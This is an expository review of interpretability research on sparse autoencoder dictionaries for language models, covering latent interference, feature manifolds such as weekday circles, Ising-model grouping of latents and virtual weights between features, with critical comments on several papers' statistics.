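The average squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of what each latent contributes alone, plus twice the sum of the effective interference over all pairs. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive value constructive, meaning that the pair makes the reconstruction longer, and a negative value destructive, meaning that the pair makes it shorter. Prieto and colleagues instead use "constructive interference" for overlap that helps the model.

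Four types of SAE were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. During training, the squared cosines across the whole dictionary increased, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training was separating latents that fire together while other latents overlapped.

The decoder cosines also depended on the encoder. When the encoder directions had to equal the decoder directions, with no offset, pairs of latents that often fired together had nearly perpendicular directions. With a free encoder, as in most SAEs, many of these pairs had positive cosines, while their encoder-to-decoder products stayed near zero. With the free encoder, the magnitudes of constructive and destructive interference added up to 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Interference was also substantial in separately trained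 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

The activations were the same in the controlled experiment, so a positive cosine between two latents isn't direct evidence about the model. Effective interference is a better measure of how a dictionary uses its directions, but if a general latent splits into two narrow ones that never fire together, their effective interference is zero, however similar their meanings and directions.

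### Analogies

Differences between directions might represent relations that single directions don't. In research on word vectors, for example, "woman" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "king", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. If the differences are parallel but unequal in length, the words form a trapezoid.

Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms and trapezoids in Gemma 2 2B. They took the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped the differences with k-means, so that each group would ideally represent one relation, such as country to capital. Rescaling the differences to the same length before clustering lets the method find trapezoids as well.

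The first search for parallelograms used the decoder directions of latents and produced mostly noise. The second used the model's own activations in early layers, for word pairs with known relations. Most of these sets of four words were also far from forming a parallelogram.

They blamed distractor features, properties unrelated to meaning that also affect the differences. In layer 0, the direction along which the differences varied most mainly corresponded to word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". If both pairs shift by 1 along a "capital of" direction and by 0.2 per letter along a length direction, the two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.73. Removing the length direction raises the similarity to 1.

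Li and colleagues removed such directions using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps the directions in which different relations are far apart relative to the variation within each relation. The word pairs then formed much tighter groups, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became clear.

There is still little evidence for parallelograms among latents, because the improvement was in model activations. LDA also requires labels for which pairs share a relation, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can separate a small number of pairs even if the labels are random. A stronger test would be to fit LDA on some word pairs and look for parallelograms among others, which Li and colleagues don't describe doing.

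### Whether latents that fire together lie together

Li and colleagues' larger-scale test used a dictionary for layer 12 with about 16,000 latents, of which 41 were active on an average token. They had already grouped the latents by which ones fired together within 256-token blocks, without using the decoder directions. On a t-SNE map of those directions, the group for code and mathematics occupied its own region, and so did the groups for prose. They called these regions "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

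They checked the match in the full space in two ways:

1. They grouped the latents again by the cosines between their directions, and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information. This is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.
2. They trained a linear classifier to predict a latent's firing group from its direction, using 80% of the latents, and tested it on the other 20%.

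Of the five scores compared for joint firing, the phi coefficient gave the best match in both tests. With phi, agreement between the groupings was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its average on random directions.

These numbers measure how unlikely the match would be by chance, not how close it is. With 16,000 latents, shuffled labels give almost the same score every time. With two equal groups, the standard deviation would be only about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would be a score of about 0.06. The two groupings would then agree on roughly 64% of latents, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would be a score of about 0.16.

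The classifier's result may be the larger effect, even though it is fewer standard deviations from chance. The classifier was tested on only about 3,300 latents, so its accuracy on random directions should vary by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A gap of 74 standard deviations would then be tens of percentage points.

The shuffled-label baseline shows how often unrelated groupings would agree, and the random-direction baseline shows that the classifier can't predict the groups from just any set of vectors. But both baselines break the link between a latent's direction and its firing, and part of that link comes from how an SAE works.

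Two latents with similar encoder directions tend to fire on the same inputs. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two latents' encoder readings would equal the cosine between their encoder directions. Decoder directions often resemble encoder directions, so decoder geometry is likely to partly match which latents fire together, even if the model has no lobes.

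A stricter baseline would draw random encoder directions, compute new firings from them on the same text, and repeat the grouping. This would show how much of the match comes from the encoder alone. Feature splitting could also add to the match by producing latents that share part of their direction and fire on the same topics.

Individual pairs show the same tendency as the groups. A latent had a higher phi with its nearest neighbours by cosine than with a random latent. The difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12, perhaps because many latents in early layers respond to a single token.

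### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and tested whether it had the same spread along every axis. They computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which give the variance along each of the cloud's main axes, from widest to narrowest.

The eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, so they fell along a nearly straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. The slope over the 100 largest eigenvalues was steepest in the middle of the model:

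| Directions | Slope | Largest eigenvalue relative to the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | About 3 times |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | About 9 times |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | About 3 times |

For 16,000 random directions, the largest eigenvalue would be only about 1.1 times the 100th, so the cloud is clearly not random. But its shape is less extreme than "power law" might suggest. Width is the square root of variance, so even in layer 12 the cloud is only about three times as wide along its first axis as along its hundredth.

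Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. The slope is indirect evidence for this because every latent counts once in the spectrum, however often it fires. If a wider dictionary split one base64 latent into fifty, the cloud would stretch in the base64 direction even though the model had not changed. The slope for the model's activations was also much shallower than the slope for the latents, which suggests that the dictionary contributes to the shape.

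They also estimated how clustered the cloud is by comparing its entropy with that of a smooth Gaussian cloud of the same overall shape. By their definition, a larger difference means stronger clustering, but they describe the difference as smaller in the middle layers and conclude that clustering is strongest there. These two statements contradict each other under that definition, so it is unclear which layers have the most clustered directions.

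## Groups of features that represent one continuous quantity

A circle spans two dimensions, so if the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction can represent them. A group of latents has to represent them jointly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched trained dictionaries for such groups and found the weekday and month circles mentioned earlier.

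### What counts as a single feature

Engels and colleagues allow a feature to have several dimensions, so they need a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features that appear side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it in one of two ways:

- The two parts vary independently. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, since knowing one says little about the other.
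- The two parts never occur together. If every dog breed has its own direction, a dog of one breed uses only one of them.

A circle can't be split into two independent features, or into two features that are rarely active together. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, so the two coordinates aren't independent. Both coordinates are also nonzero at nearly every point, however the axes are rotated.

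Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers compute two scores for each two-dimensional cloud of points. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations, and a low value means the cloud is close to two independent features. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. If the points lie on two crossing lines, a band along one of them contains at least half the points, whereas any narrow band across a circle contains less than half.

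### Finding the circles

The search has three steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosines between their decoder directions.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only that group's latents, and skip tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Plot the result along its main directions of variation and compute the two indices.

Grouping features by cosine can recover a circle if the method follows chains of neighbours, even though opposite points have opposite directions. Seven directions spaced evenly around a plane have a cosine of 0.62 with their nearest neighbours, −0.22 with the next ones along and −0.90 with the ones after that, so links between nearest neighbours can join all seven. In Mistral 7B, the researchers linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5 and took the connected components. The features in the real weekday groups also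 share a direction for overall strength, which raises their cosines and makes the shape more like a cone than a flat circle.

Spectral clustering sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. Inspecting about half the groups revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. A score combining the two indices ranked these groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, but a different way of combining the same indices ranked the months 105th. The indices therefore narrow the search, but someone still has to look at the plots, and many high-scoring groups have no known meaning.

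The researchers don't know why they found so few of these groups. Other groups might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might miss them, or there might not be many to find.

### Whether the model uses the circles

A circle could exist in the activations without the model using it. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 equivalent questions about months, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

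For the two models that could do the task, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the starting day's position on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the position's angle.

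This first plane came from the arithmetic questions themselves. A stricter test used the plane that the dictionary search had found in layer 8 of Mistral. The table gives the average score of the original answer minus that of the new answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect:

| Plane, fitted at layer 8 | Effect at layer 8 | Effect at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From the arithmetic questions | −2.58 | 0.03 |
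| From the dictionary | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The dictionary's plane was slightly worse at its own layer but still worked two layers earlier, where the other plane had no useful effect. This is good evidence that the group of latents captures something the model uses, at least for weekdays.

### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also had some evidence that the positions between two days are meaningful, which these interventions don't show because they moved the activation from one day to another. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In the Mistral dictionary, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

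Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation around it at constant speed. In layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother.

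They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Previous research had found that models tend to be less sensitive near naturally occurring activations. On the weekday plane, sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, one for each day, which extended from the centre like spokes.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between the days:

- **Time of day.** Adding a clock time rotated a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused rotations of a similar size. When the model had to predict the hour a train leaves, moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
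- **Uncertainty.** For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, not around the ring towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In web pages, the activations for a single day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text shifting all seven days together. Removing this shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clear clusters.

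The time-of-day result is a strong objection to reading the ring as a clock. The sensitivity result is a weaker one, because the scores for weekday names in the model's output account for part of the pattern, and nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. Weekdays are also an easy case for this argument, since there are only seven. The researchers leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work. Their results don't contradict the arithmetic experiments, because a model could use the order of seven points without using the gaps between them.

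### Two ways to rebuild a curve

If the weekdays are seven points, a dictionary with one latent per day describes them well. A truly continuous quantity has no such natural number of latents. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and decoder directions of length one. The following codes all rebuild every point exactly, using the smallest possible strengths for the directions listed:

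| Decoder directions | Latents active on a typical point | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, at right angles, with offset (−1, −1) | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4, spaced 90 degrees apart | 2 | 1.27 |
| 8, spaced 45 degrees apart | 2 | 1.05 |
| 24, spaced 15 degrees apart | 2 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the point's angle. The same two latents fire everywhere and serve as coordinates. The 1 is added because strengths can't be negative. But the decoder adds its own offset on every token, so this solution suits a circle that is always present, or one whose points already lie away from the origin.

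In the other rows, each latent fires on only part of the circle, and a point's position determines which latents are active. The L1 penalty falls as the number of latents grows, with most of the drop coming while the number is still small. With 24 latents, a dictionary could represent each point using just the nearest latent, with an average squared error of only 0.006.

Trained SAEs show both patterns. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents on a circle, both latents were active on every point and the decoder's offset centred the result. With ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and only some latents were active on each point. The researchers then trained a 64-latent SAE on data from two circles in perpendicular planes. Clustering its decoder directions by angle correctly separated the two circles.

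### Latents spent on one curve

Covering a circle with many latents could use up capacity that rarer features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing up a budget. A manifold here means a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle, on which the activations for one quantity lie. If a dictionary has N latents, training should choose how many to give each feature so as to minimise

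Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on that feature. The formula assumes that each latent is assigned to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption.

One latent is enough to capture an ordinary on/off feature, and a second does not reduce the loss further. A dictionary with N latents should then learn the N most common features. For a manifold, each extra latent might reduce the loss a little more. If the manifold is common enough, an extra latent for it can reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

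Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that a manifold keeps rewarding extra latents. Michaud and colleagues derive two outcomes:

- If α is less than β, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its width.
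- If β is less than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 1,000 times wider finds only about 160 times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all of the remaining latents went to the manifold.

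Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the shapes. SAEs trained on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, could keep using more latents. For some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss had not levelled off with at least 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

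The likely explanation is that a ReLU latent has a flat boundary. If a latent fires when the input's projection onto its direction is above 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on either side at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, and it does not fire at radius 0.5. It therefore can't represent a fixed range of angles when the radius varies. A latent with a threshold of zero covers 90 degrees on either side at every radius, and four of these are enough for a circle.

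The cone-shaped weekday groups suggest that features in language models vary in strength. Michaud and colleagues think this variation is probably the strongest argument that few latents are wasted on manifolds in practice.

They also checked whether many latents were crowded onto one small manifold, which would give their decoder directions neighbours with cosines close to 1. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents had stopped firing. Many of the latents still active in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Perhaps several latents had begun to cover a manifold during training and the extra ones had then stopped firing. Close neighbours were more common in a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1,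 but they might just have been duplicates.

The attempt to estimate α is less convincing. The researchers measured how quickly firing frequencies fall from the most common latents to the rarest, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in two Gemma dictionaries, and inferred an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so the measured slopes would make α negative. Latents also need not match features one to one. The researchers leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

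### Activations as sums of points on curves

In a separate project from the one on preference data, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked what it would mean for a dictionary to represent a manifold well. They extend the linear representation hypothesis by writing an activation as

x = Σᵢ∈S fᵢ(mᵢ)

S is the small set of concepts present in the input, mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept i, and fᵢ places that point in the activation space. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, one term would be a point on the temperature curve and another a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula becomes the ordinary hypothesis of scaled directions. They use the formula as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

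To show that such shapes are common, they collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine quantities. Temperatures and ages formed lines, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it.

They also tested whether moving along these shapes changes the model's behaviour. For temperature, the prompt was "Today it's [a number] degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is". They divided the temperatures into bins, computed the average activation for each bin, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order. Moves between colours, ages, years and days also gave smooth changes.

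The steering test shows that the positions affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the positions between the averages, because when Gupta and colleagues steered weekdays, the changes were smooth at a layer near the output but stepwise at a layer near the input. Layer 19 lies between those two layers. Intermediate temperatures do at least occur in real inputs.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

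Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. If k is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold, there must be a group S* of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σᵢ∈S* zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i on that point, dᵢ is its decoder direction and ε is the error allowed. The number k can be larger than the number of quantities that vary. A single angle specifies a point on a circle, but the circle needs a plane, so k is 2. A doughnut-shaped surface, or torus, has two angles and k is 4 in the form they use.

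They prove that capture follows if k latents span the right space, the reconstruction is accurate, and the dictionary's mutual coherence μ (its largest absolute cosine) satisfies

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If directions overlap by less than 1/3 for a circle, or 1/7 for the torus, a good solver will always pick the right group of latents over any other combination.

Real dictionaries are very unlikely to meet this condition, because a single pair of opposite latents breaks it. Two neighbours among the 24 latents around the circle already have a cosine of 0.97. The proof also assumes an idealised solver instead of the SAE's one-step encoder. It describes conditions under which capture would happen, but provides little evidence that it does happen.

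When more than k latents are available for a manifold, the SAE can assign different ones to different parts, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They compare it to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one particular area. Tiling can take two forms, so there are three regimes in all:

| Regime | Number of latents | How they fire along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
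| Capture | About k | The same latents fire at every point |
| Shattering | Many more than k | Each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several latents fire at each point, in overlapping sets that change gradually |

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately. Dilution is hardest to interpret because its latents are neither shared coordinates nor clean labels for separate values.

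### A test with 48 known shapes

To see when each regime occurs, the researchers built artificial data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 manifolds in total, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate training.

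They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, each allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active. That is about ten latents per manifold, when each shape needs no more than four dimensions. To measure capture, they looked at the samples containing a given manifold and followed these steps:

1. Choose the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variation in that manifold's true contribution.
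2. Subtract what this direction explains, and choose the next latent in the same way.
3. Rebuild the contribution using only the chosen latents, at the strengths the SAE gave them.
4. Compute R² and see whether it is close to 1 once there are k latents.

The results followed the expected sequence as the number of active latents increased. With very few, the SAE reused latents across unrelated shapes and broke up each manifold. With a few more, it came closest to capturing the manifolds. With many, redundant latents fired at each point and the manifolds became diluted.

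Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked at about four active latents, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. Each sample contains four manifolds, and each manifold needs between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing all of them would take about ten active latents. The peak may be only the best of several partial results. The firing patterns separated the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with the estimate of ten.

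### What happens in Llama

For the real model, the researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the number on each token. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must also reconstruct the activations without the rest. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and the main analysis kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

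None of this produced compact capture. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. This fits dilution better than either of the other regimes, though individual cases may differ.

Some of the latents for calendar years responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years. No single latent represented a position on the helix, and a reader who saw only a "years ending in 7" latent wouldn't suspect there was a helix.

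The researchers also compared different SAEs and found that their decoder directions matched only weakly, but their patterns of activity on inputs from a single manifold matched closely. This suggests that the SAEs divide up the same shape in different ways, which may explain some of the variation between dictionaries trained on the same model.

### The Ising model

If a manifold's latents are scattered through a dictionary, someone has to find them. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to nerve cells. It gives a probability to every possible pattern of latents being on or off:

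p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The state sᵢ is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, so the model ignores how strongly latents fire.

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. With no couplings, a latent that fires half the time has a field of 0, and one that fires on 1% of tokens has a field of −2.3. A latent that fires on nearly every token gets a large positive field, which explains, without any couplings, why a simple count would show it co-occurring with every other latent.

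The coupling Jᵢⱼ is the direct tendency of two latents to have the same state. The product sᵢsⱼ is +1 when both are on or both are off, and −1 when only one is on, so a positive coupling makes agreement more likely and a negative one less likely. If the coupling is zero, the two latents are independent given the states of all the others.

For just two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of ad/(bc), using the counts from the two-by-two table for simple co-activation scores. Take two latents that each fire in 1% of blocks:

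| Data | Phi | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 blocks, both fire in 50 | 0.495 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 blocks, both fire in 1, as expected by chance | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million blocks, both fire in 10, where chance predicts 1,000 | −0.01 | −1.16 |

In the last row, phi is close to zero even though the exclusion is very strong, while the coupling is nearly as far from zero as in the first row. This difference matters for shattered manifolds because their latents tend not to activate together.

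Couplings can also remove indirect links. The two latents in the earlier example, which fire only in mathematics blocks, have a coupling of 0.62 when considered alone. If the dictionary also has a latent that fires on exactly the mathematics blocks, the coupling between the two falls to zero, because the third latent explains why they coincide. Without such a latent, the misleading coupling remains.

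### Fitting the couplings

Computing the exact probability of a pattern requires a sum over every possible pattern, which is impossible for more than a few dozen latents. Bhalla and colleagues use an approximation called pseudo-likelihood. It relies on the much simpler probability that one latent is on, given the states of the others:

P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)))

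This is a logistic regression that predicts latent i from all the other latents. Fitting adjusts the fields and couplings to make these predictions as accurate as possible across all latents together, while keeping Jᵢⱼ equal to Jⱼᵢ. A penalty discourages large couplings, and the extended Bayesian information criterion sets its strength. Without the penalty, a pair that never fired together could get a coupling of minus infinity.

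A complete fit for a dictionary of 32,768 latents would have about 537 million couplings. Many would be between latents that fire together only a few times or never, so this method has the same shortage of data as simple counts.

After the fit, the researchers drop the signs of the couplings, since latents of one manifold can have positive or negative couplings, and run the Louvain algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled latents. Captured manifolds have positive couplings because the same latents fire together at every point, while shattered ones have negative couplings because each latent fires where the others don't. Diluted manifolds have a mixture, which makes their groups harder to find. The researchers also check whether each group's activity varies mainly along a few dimensions, as it should for a manifold.

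Latents that don't belong to the same manifold can also have a negative coupling. On single tokens, latents for unrelated words such as "Monday" and "banana" exclude each other just as those for "Monday" and "Tuesday" do. A positive coupling can link two separate concepts that often appear together. The method finds latents with a direct statistical relation, but deciding whether they represent one quantity also requires the check on dimensions and someone's judgement.

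### Which score finds the groups

Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores on latents whose groups they already knew. They chose the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and scored every pair. A good score should be high for pairs within a group and low for pairs from different groups.

| Score | Separation of the three groups |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Among the two clearest |
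| Conditional probability of firing together | Among the two clearest |
| Pointwise mutual information | Not among the clearest |
| Pearson correlation of strengths | Failed |
| Cosine between decoder directions | Failed |

They conclude that latents belong to one manifold because of when they fire rather than their directions. There is a good argument for this, since latents in the same group need not have similar directions. Under capture, a group's directions can be perpendicular, like the axes of a plane. Under tiling, latents for distant parts of the manifold can point in very different directions.

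But the test used only nine latents, which give nine pairs within groups and 27 between them. The selection method may also have put cosine at a disadvantage, because it subtracts what the first latent explains before choosing the second and so tends to pick directions that overlap little. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays and months with cosine, but they had whole clusters to work with and followed chains of neighbours. The evidence seems to show that cosine can miss manifold groups, but not that it generally does.

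Conditional probability also did about as well as the Ising model in this comparison and is much easier to compute, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the Ising model. The Ising model's advantages in handling indirect links and exclusion should matter more across a whole dictionary, which the comparison didn't test.

The researchers then ran the full search, without labels, on a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already identified using labelled data. It also found a group they hadn't known about, which they call "epistemic uncertainty". Its latents fire in scientific text, and position within the group seems to follow the degree of measurement error or imprecision. They present this single example as a hypothesis generated by the search. Showing that the model uses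 this group would require an intervention like the one on the weekday circle.

Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about relying on such searches. Many latents respond to parts of several manifolds, which blurs the firing patterns that the couplings summarise. A search can also recover a manifold only as well as the dictionary has divided it up. They call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution", to be used until there are dictionaries whose basic unit is a whole manifold, perhaps built from blocks of latents.

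## Measuring how features act on one another in the model

To find out whether one feature acts on another, researchers either calculate the effect from the network's weights or change a feature in the running model and record what happens. Co-activation is not enough evidence, because two latents that always fire together may not affect each other. For example, a latent in layer 5 and another in layer 6 may both fire because they respond to the word "China", and switching one off might leave the other unchanged. The angle between two features is not enough either, because their directions can overlap in a way that no later part of the network uses.

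### Virtual weights

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. The dot product of latent i's decoder direction and a later latent j's encoder direction is called a virtual weight:

Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · wⱼ

If Vᵢⱼ is 0.3 and latent i fires at strength 2, latent i adds 0.6 to the reading of latent j on the same token. Costa and Tolooshams used the same product within a single dictionary, where it measures how much latents disturb one another's readings. When the latents are in different layers, it can describe a step in the network's computation.

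The calculation is only valid if everything between the two latents is linear. Each layer also contains a block of neurons, the MLP, whose response to one latent depends on whatever else is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. This is a sparse dictionary that they trained to predict the outputs of the MLPs, so that its latents can stand in for the neurons. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for each MLP output it helps to predict, at that layer and all later ones. Its virtual weight to latent j uses the sum of the decoder directions for the layers before j:

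Vᵢⱼ = (Σₗ dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) · wⱼ

This direct path is the same on every input, but latent i can also act on latent j through attention heads or intermediate latents. Attention heads move information between tokens, so they can carry latent i's contribution to a later token. A head multiplies the contribution by a fixed matrix and then scales it by the later token's attention weight on the earlier token, which varies from prompt to prompt.

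Virtual weights describe a replacement network that has latents in place of neurons. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement network had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. A virtual weight is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and confirming it requires an intervention.

### Links between latents that never meet

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so nearly every pair of latents has a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that never fire on the same token. Even a large weight between two latents that never fire together has no effect when the model processes ordinary text.

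When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a latent that promotes names of games, many of the connected latents had no clear link to games. They then examined 1,000 latents over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that never fired together in this sample. Some of these pairs may fire together too rarely for the sample to include a case, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

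To reduce this problem, they multiply each weight by a measure of co-activation. Their preferred score is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERAᵢⱼ = ( E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ] ) × Vᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the source and target latents, and E is the average over all tokens. The fraction is the source's average strength, with more weight on tokens where the target is strong. A simpler version, ERA, averages the source's strength over all tokens but counts it as zero wherever the target is off.

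Suppose the target fires on 1% of tokens, always at strength 2. Source A fires at strength 1 on half of those tokens, and source B fires at strength 1 on one in 10,000 of them:

| | A to target | B to target |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ] | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| TWERA | 0.15 | 0.00009 |

B's raw weight is three times A's, but A's TWERA is more than 1,000 times B's. For the game latent, sorting by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a latent for Ultimate frisbee.

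TWERA can give a tiny weight a high score. A source with a weight of 0.01 would score 0.3, twice A's score, if it fired at strength 30 whenever the target did. The researchers found many tiny weights with high scores, which suggests that co-activation can dominate the result. TWERA also misses inhibition. If a source has a weight of −0.9 and always keeps the target silent, the two never fire together, so the TWERA is zero even though the source controls the target completely.

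### Whether large weights matter

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They estimated each virtual weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities. For samples of these weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much the model's loss rises when the weight is removed.

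The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from the same token. But for a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and easy to understand. The size of a virtual weight is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to how features act on one another.

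Reading one path alone can also mislead. One latent fires on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs from the direct path come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the latent through attention, with nearly equal size and opposite sign, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount. The weights that matter are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the latent from firing on those tokens.

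Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of weights while raising the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.33 nats at the end of training. But about 99 million weights remain, 34 times as many as the original model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Although removing interference makes individual connections easier to read, it did not produce a short wiring diagram even for this tiny model. The researchers think a different set of units might produce one.

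### Graphs for one prompt

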